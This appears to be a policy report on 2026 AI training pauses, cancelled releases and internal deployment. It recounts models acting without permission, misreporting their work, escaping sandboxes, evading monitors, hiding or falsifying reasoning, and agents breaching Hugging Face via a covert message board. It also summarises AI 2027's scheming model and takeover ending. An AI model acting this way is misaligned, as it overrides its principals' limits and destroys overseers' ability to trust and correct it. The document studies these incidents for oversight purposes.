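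OpenAI also confirms that its pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, but gives no dates. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) shows that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking about a pause in training by 30 July, so the "August" pause may have begun in July. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

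OpenAI stressed in its policy newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". The company used the time to isolate its research systems and expand its monitoring. The monitoring system should now raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

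OpenAI has not said how much this costly security work delayed any model. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. In *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, The Straits Times quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company must also be willing to hold off on further scaling when it is not confident enough in safety.

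On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to be offline exploited a network flaw and got answers from a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI detected the problem within its target time, but if the alert was in the most serious category, staff took about five times as long to act as the procedure allowed.

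After this incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation, and also stopped running its most capable models with tools. The pause lasted 11 days by unwire.hk's dates, but Bloomberg (2026) reported on 17 November that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI may have restarted some work in October and the rest later, as it had in the summer.

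### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. This was a different model from the one that reached the chatbot. In late September, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model didn't meet OpenAI's standards. It sometimes acted without the user's permission and wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

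OpenAI's statement doesn't support some reports' description of GPT-6.1 Astra as a limited release. Jain explained why the model would not go to users, and Bloomberg says that OpenAI scrapped it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

OpenAI kept most of its work on the cancelled model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company kept the underlying base model for later versions of GPT-6. It planned to find the cause of the bad behaviour and use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour. The cancellation therefore wasted some of the later training but not the pretraining.

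Jain also described a trade-off in the design of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. But a more persistent model may also be more likely to exceed its instructions. The delay kept this improvement from users who wanted a more persistent assistant, though the same persistence may have made the model less safe.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October. It released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 17 to 47 days later than planned. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that on a test of multi-step professional work, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, which gives some idea of what customers missed.

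Suppose a customer was spending $30,000 a month on GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.1 would have been as efficient as GPT-6.2. If the test results carry over to the customer's work, the same work would have cost less than $10,000 a month, so each month of delay cost the customer more than $20,000. The real loss was probably smaller, because GPT-6.1 may not have had all the improvements in GPT-6.2. Customers could also switch to a cheaper model, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra from late October.

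The safety gain from the delay is harder to see. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. Misleading reports were one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring.

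The delay may still have prevented something worse, since GPT-6.2 could be much more honest than GPT-6.1 even if it is no better than GPT-6. To measure that benefit, OpenAI would have to publish results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests.

OpenAI also lost some of its lead in released models during this period. Mowshowitz says that Epoch AI's capability index puts GPT-6.2 Astra about level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, whereas Anthropic had previously trailed. He suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up anyway, so the delay may not explain the whole change.

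### Anthropic's delays

According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the clearest claim by any developer that a delay in 2026 reduced its lead. Selected partners were using Mythos for part of those four months, so the loss came partly from the limited release.

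The US government's suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic's model for general use, reportedly lasted about 18 days. It could help measure what a new model is worth to its developer. Customers still had Anthropic's older models, so comparing their spending before, during and after the suspension would show how much Fable 5 added. The case doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic would give up by choice, because the company was following an order.

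Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November, Amodei announced the company's best-known delay, which moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, at least six weeks later. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, quotes him as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

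Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month before this announcement, in its prospectus of 26 October, so the company made the decision before that date.

During the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and revised its training data. Small-scale research continued. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

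Several news reports also said, correctly, that Anthropic had put new releases on hold, but this is separate from its delay of full internal deployment of a frontier model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the two as one delay. In the passage he quotes, Amodei describes a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Amodei adds that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment while it strengthened its monitoring.

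Amodei does not say how long the release pause will last. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had updated Mythos and Fable in recent months. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

The 2026 delays affected different stages, and so did their costs:

| Case | Stage held back | Length | Stated reason | Use of the time | Rivals' releases meanwhile | Evidence of cost |
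|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos | General release | About four months | Hacking ability | Selected partners repaired software | GPT-5.5 | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Hugging Face breach; Astra's hacking ability | Better isolation and monitoring | Unclear without exact dates | "Great cost and delays", with no figure |
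| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and use with tools | 11 days, perhaps longer for some work | A model evaded its network limits | Cutting off internet access | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | OpenAI claims competitive harm, with no figure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Cancelled; replacement 17 to 47 days late | Unauthorized actions and misleading reports | Planned investigation and retraining | Gemini 4 models, Claude Fable 5.2 | Rival drew level on one index |
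| Anthropic's next base model | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | Staff moved to safety; restricted clusters | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | None yet |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | General release | No end date | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Improving the classifiers | Unclear without a start date | "Costly", with no figure |

Rivals continued to release models during most of these delays. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the same day as the news of GPT-6.1's cancellation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary on a less reliable site, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. These releases gave customers alternatives, but none of the companies has published figures on how many customers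 switched.

The pretraining delay can't have reduced sales of the next model yet, because it would still have been in training. Any loss will come in 2027. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about 12–23% of a six-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one.

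Each week of delay also holds back more progress when models are improving faster. METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. At that rate, six weeks of delay holds back as much progress as 12 weeks would have in 2025. The loss may be smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic can use the idle chips for smaller experiments or for customers.

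Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, because investors had known about it since October. The company had also been publicly traded for only 11 days, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes.

Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, built faster with Claude's help. Mynavi News links this to falls in the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday. Some buyers of Anthropic's shares may have been reacting to that news rather than to the delay.

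### Why Amodei thinks time is worth more now

The six-week delay is a small part of a plan that Amodei set out in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that calls to slow AI in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, and he writes that studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

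He thinks today's models are good enough to study because they show these problems. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk by spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment, if a slowdown gave them that time before models reached critical capabilities.

This claim is about the productivity of safety research, which strongly affected the results of the formal models. The incidents of 2026 support part of it, since they gave OpenAI specific faults to investigate. But GPT-6.2's test results show that finding a fault doesn't guarantee a quick repair. The contrast with 2023 is also less clear because Amodei held back the first Claude in 2022 partly for safety testing, so he must have thought even then that some uses of extra time were worthwhile.

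Two developments changed Amodei's mind about pacing. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. He thinks it has drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer of 2026. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He worries that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

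The first essay proposes three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, democratic countries would coordinate standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. Anthropic, by contrast, acted alone when it delayed pretraining, and the six-week delay is only 6–12% of the extra year or two that he hopes for.

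The second essay turns the plan into five principles for legislation. Mynavi News describes them in some detail:

- Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before general release.
- A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block their training or use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
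- A new model would have to wait before helping to build a stronger one.
- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security.

Amodei also considers pacing AI development by limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research. According to Johnson, Amodei prefers blocking models that lack safeguards, because this gives developers an incentive to make their technology safer. Under such a rule, a company that solves its safety problems sooner can proceed sooner, whereas a computing limit would hold it back even after it had solved them.

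### How a waiting period would work

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the fourth principle as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for security and safety research if it has found the model safe for internal use. Amodei wants the legally required wait to start at 60 to 90 days, and he would let a qualified agency extend it substantially.

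The purpose is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, where a model builds its successor without human involvement and the successor does the same. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. The wait would give people time to study each model before it shapes the next.

A waiting period is almost the reverse of a release delay, because the developer may sell the model during the 14 days but can't use it to increase its own technical lead. The rule therefore costs little revenue at first, but it slows the developer's research. The size of the slowdown depends on how much better the new model is than the one it replaces.

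During the wait, the old model can continue the research. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one, the wait delays the next model by

length of wait × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, for example, the developer does half as much work during a 14-day wait as it would have done otherwise, so it loses seven days. This assumes that the work on the next model takes longer than the wait. With three invented values of s, the delay to each new model would be:

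| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait slows progress only a little while each model is slightly more useful for research than the last, but much more when AI begins to sharply speed up its own development. In the extreme case, older models and human researchers contribute nothing, and every new model needs the one before it. A 14-day wait would then allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four.

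A legal wait that applied equally to all American developers would leave their positions relative to one another roughly unchanged. It would mainly shorten their lead over China. If a 90-day wait delayed each model by 45 days and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a lead of six to 12 months would last for about four to eight generations of models. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, which would offset some of this loss by slowing Chinese developers too.

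Such a rule also needs clear boundaries. Anthropic's version applies to models that advance the frontier, and the proposed law to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer could try to avoid both by making many small improvements. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research during the 14 days. Much alignment work also makes models more useful, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it counts.

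### Objections to Amodei's plan

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly small. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will take AI beyond Anthropic's control, and that no useful progress happens during the waits. The voluntary rule then gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls these assumptions optimistic, and the formula above gives an even smaller gain of 42 days if each new model doubles the speed of research.

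If each of Häggström's six generations waited the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law, the total delay would be 360 to 540 days, or about one to one and a half years. That is close to the extra time that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. By his standard, the proposed law might gain enough time, but the voluntary rule can't.

Häggström's main complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. He therefore thinks Anthropic should stop unilaterally and use the decision to warn the public.

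Amodei doesn't seem to have answered Häggström directly, but he explains in his second essay why he rejects that conclusion. Besides worrying about authoritarian states, he believes that companies can build AI safely and that its benefits are great. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. The two men therefore disagree about whether Anthropic is on track to cause a disaster. They also disagree about what would happen if it stopped. If other companies quickly took its place, the world would gain little time and might lose a relatively careful developer, but the delay might be much longer than six weeks if the decision shocked governments into acting.

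Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the proposed legislation. He supports leaving states free to pass stricter laws and keeping companies liable for harm, and he agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. But he objects to the plan's underlying belief that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

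Mowshowitz also criticizes the "race to the top", Amodei's name for prompting other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks spreading them is too small a benefit to justify speeding up the field. He adds that a company in second place can also set an example.

Amodei partly concedes that last point in a footnote, saying the approach still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. As evidence, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz accepts that this can work but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job.

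The harm from a delay depends mainly on how much influence Anthropic would lose by dropping to second place. If it would lose little, then losing its lead to a delay would do little damage to safety, and the company could wait longer.

Anthropic's competitors have responded in different ways so far. On the day of the second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). But publishing a proposal is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than postponing a training run, and Google was still releasing new models that month.

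Competitors may also doubt that the delay happened as Anthropic describes it. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date or any evidence that pretraining had not begun. The newsletter still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The evaluators from METR and other organizations who now work inside Anthropic could check the new start date and the 14-day wait if Anthropic lets them see its training schedule and publish their findings.

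## Continued internal use while release waits

A developer that keeps a finished model internal prevents outside criminals from misusing it and rivals from training on its outputs. The model can still be stolen, and spies may have more reason to steal a model they can't buy.

Some risks are greater inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers often give their own staff versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. Developers may also let a model read private code, start training runs or direct other models. A customer's chatbot has none of these permissions, so the same fault can do more damage in an internal model.

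In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, warns that a misaligned model might run without authorization inside the company or corrupt its successor. Releasing the successor would then expose customers to the fault despite the delay.

Withholding a model can also speed up its developer's progress. The chips that would have run the model for customers can run it for the company's researchers instead, unless they are needed to serve older models to customers. If the model is good at AI research, the company may develop its next model sooner than if it had released this one.

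Internal-only use also concentrates power. A limited release gives access to some outsiders but not others, while an internal-only model can be used only by one company's leaders and staff. They could use it to compete with the company's own customers or to influence politics, and the public might not know the model existed.

### The Axios investigation

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an investigation of the dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources inside and outside the companies. They said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the released ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Part of the dispute was whether to keep all future frontier models internal.

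The most serious allegations from sources are that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If this is true, it weakens the case for internal-only use as well as for release, because developers rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour by their own agents.

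Employees also told Axios that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios article doesn't name these employees or give the executives' response. Two dozen sources show that the debate is real, but not how many of the companies' thousands of employees share the concern. The sources gave no figures for how often models hid their reasoning or escaped control. As Inc. Russia points out, the companies keep the details of these models secret, so outsiders can't judge the size of the danger.

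An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. In the quoted replies, neither spokesperson disputed the claims about hidden reasoning. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public should hear directly from the employees.

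### OpenAI's suspended internal model

A developer can limit and monitor internal use, as OpenAI did earlier in 2026 with a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during this internal use, the model behaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it.

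Rivals can learn from an internal model they have never used. In one test, OpenAI staff asked an internal model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub, and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the new technique and used it in a series of record-breaking entries. One entry came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the OpenAI model.

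In another case, the model got past a security check while trying to recover other systems' private solutions, and told the user what it was doing. The sequence as a whole was unacceptable, even though each step looked fine by itself. OpenAI suspended internal access and built a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. The company also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer.

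OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Such a command might be a minor fault on a test machine but a serious one on a machine running important work.

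OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since. The case is good evidence that a developer can discover faults through cautious internal use and withdraw a model while few people depend on it. It provides little evidence of how often the new safeguards fail, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of sessions and tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure it had designed them to catch.

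A clean record over many sessions doesn't rule out later failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff run 1,000 independent sessions and see no serious failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. If the company then ran 10,000 sessions a day, it could have up to about 30 serious failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the monitors notice every failure.

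### The Hugging Face attack

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators connected the company's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release, so delaying public release could not have prevented it.

The agents were taking a difficult hacking test with reduced safeguards, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities. They escaped their isolation, shared discoveries through an unauthorized message board, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for help with the test. They had been getting round OpenAI's controls for two months:

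| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents during training |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, then repairs the affected service |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
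| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

Isolation failed a second time on the day OpenAI finished repairing it. The people in charge of the July repair didn't know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen signs of this in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

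The attack doesn't show whether other mitigations would have worked, because OpenAI had not applied its product safeguards and its monitoring of the models' reasoning didn't cover these tests. The company later found that adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for and had used that knowledge to improve its monitors.

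A 100-fold reduction may also be too small if a company runs enough agents. Suppose agents would attack infrastructure in 10% of runs without the safeguards and 0.1% with them. If OpenAI ran each of the hacking test's 898 tasks once, it could expect about 90 attacks without the safeguards and 0.9 with them. One successful agent may be enough, because the agents in July shared what they found. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents saw the message board and refused to take part.

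The test conditions also limit what the attack shows about ordinary internal use. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack, 93% were among these 198. Agents seem to have taken greater risks when they had no legitimate way to succeed and no acceptable way to stop. OpenAI now trains its models to report broken or impossible tasks. An agent fixing ordinary software might rarely face the same pressure, although the long-running model also broke restrictions during less hostile work.

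Nobody can calculate a failure rate from one attack that became known because it was severe. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI and alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Even if the allegation is correct, calculating a rate would also require knowing how many times OpenAI ran its agents and how many incidents it missed.

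OpenAI gave outsiders limited access to examine the attack. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent a total of six days at the company and reported their findings in Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their review covered 26 June to 13 July, starting a month after the first warnings inside OpenAI. METR has since called for independent investigations of the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes address it, which could take weeks or months.

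### What developers gain from internal use

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The measure suggests a developer would lose much more by stopping internal use than by only postponing sales.

If Claude instantly finished the 26% of work it leads and everything else took as long as before, all the work together would take 74% of the original time, making the pace about 1.35 times as fast. Much of the doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR estimated therefore probably came from other sources, such as more computing power or Claude's help with work that people lead.

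The same gain raises fears of recursive self-improvement. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes growing concern about how close developers are to letting AI build more powerful models by itself.

Some internal use makes the models safer. OpenAI is investing in using its models to simulate attacks on its isolated systems, so that staff can find weaknesses before an agent exploits them. Internal use also revealed faults in the long-running model that the company's tests had missed. If OpenAI had not used the model internally after testing, it might have found these faults only after release.

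A developer can keep part of this benefit without using the model for all its research. Anthropic, for instance, allows safety research but not capability research during its 14-day wait. Barring all use of a model is safer when even the safety researchers can't contain it, as Axios's sources claim is the case with some current models.

### What the law requires

Apollo Research warned in 2025 that internal deployment could lead to a loss of control and a concentration of power that outsiders wouldn't notice. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors look for faults in a released model, but they know little about an internal one beyond what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies must submit trial plans and results before they can sell a drug.

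Kwon and Casper compared three laws and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

| Law or bill | Coverage of internal use | What the developer must provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covered when a developer puts a system into service for its own use | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
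| California's SB 53 | Covered | Quarterly risk summaries and incident reports within 15 days | No independent verification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered, within New York | Quarterly risk summaries and incident reports within 72 hours | No independent verification or protection for whistleblowers |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | No enforcement before external release | Code, data and model files if regulators ask | Regulators must already know which companies to investigate |

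The EU law exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. A model that also writes code for the company's products presumably would not qualify, but a research-only model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack might. The California and New York laws apply when a company uses a model "extensively", but do not define the word.

The timing of reports is another weakness. Developers can change an internal model continuously, but California and New York require summaries every three months and don't specify which changes need an earlier update. A company could finish a model just after one summary and use it to help build its successor before the next. Deadlines for reporting incidents also help only once the company recognizes an incident. After the first warnings in late May, OpenAI took about eight weeks to identify the link with Hugging Face.

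### Evaluators inside the companies

Voluntary evaluations now cover some of what the laws miss. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used and monitored those models. METR designed such reviews to happen periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. The companies decided which confidential information METR could publish.

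Anthropic went further in October, when it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News, relaying TechCrunch) reports that the team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions, but it can ask METR to remove certain information, such as customer data or details of a model's design. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

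In November, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The one most relevant to internal use is with Apollo Research. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, including during internal deployment, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such an attempt. Their work could provide the first independent evidence on one of the main allegations in the Axios investigation.

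The other three assessments concern training and testing more than daily use. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

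In September, Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give assessors access like an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the agreements fall short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

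These restrictions matter because the May warnings about OpenAI's agents began with an internal team and didn't reach the people who needed them. An evaluator with access to models and documents but not to ordinary staff conversations could miss a similar warning.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva carried as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

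## How policy scenarios present the choice

A policy scenario is a written future or a role-played exercise that puts a decision before its readers or players. Its writer decides whether the model in it deceives the people who train it, a question that evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to answer about real models. The writer also sets how far behind the rival is, which options the decision-makers consider and what follows from each, so one option can look much better before anyone in the story has chosen.

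Six questions help identify these assumptions: what happens if nobody acts, which options are considered, who decides, how far behind the rival is, what a delay is supposed to achieve, and who loses out from it. The answers vary widely, even among scenarios by the same authors.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined dispute, much like the real one at OpenAI and Anthropic, over whether a company should keep using a model internally once its safety staff distrust it. The company is OpenBrain, a fictional American developer whose main foreign rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese developer.

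By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. Hundreds of thousands of copies work inside the company, and the public has never heard of the model. Agent-4 also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Its training rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

An older model, Agent-3, discovers that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some safety research, as if the noise were disrupting deliberately poor work. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work doesn't require it. Each sign could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to put Agent-4 aside and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government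 sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

Some researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is just two months behind. They argue that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and better monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed.

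The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess:

| Date | After the vote to continue | After the vote to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Quick fixes make the warning signs go away | OpenBrain cuts the link between Agent-4's copies, catches them lying and shuts Agent-4 down |
| November 2027 | Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, starts work inside the company; the US turns down a Chinese offer of a pause | OpenBrain builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read; the president gives OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power |
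| December 2027 to January 2028 | Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials | DeepCent catches up; the two countries fail to agree on a slowdown; Safer-2 is both capable and honest |
| April to mid-2028 | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public | Safer-4 is superintelligent by April, and the public gets a smaller version in May |
| 2029 to 2030 | American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal, and their joint successor kills almost everyone | Poverty and many diseases disappear; a small group of people controls the AIs |

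In the scenario, humanity survives if two committee members change their minds. The close vote makes a good story, but readers shouldn't take it as a forecast that the two endings are about equally likely.

### What produces the two endings

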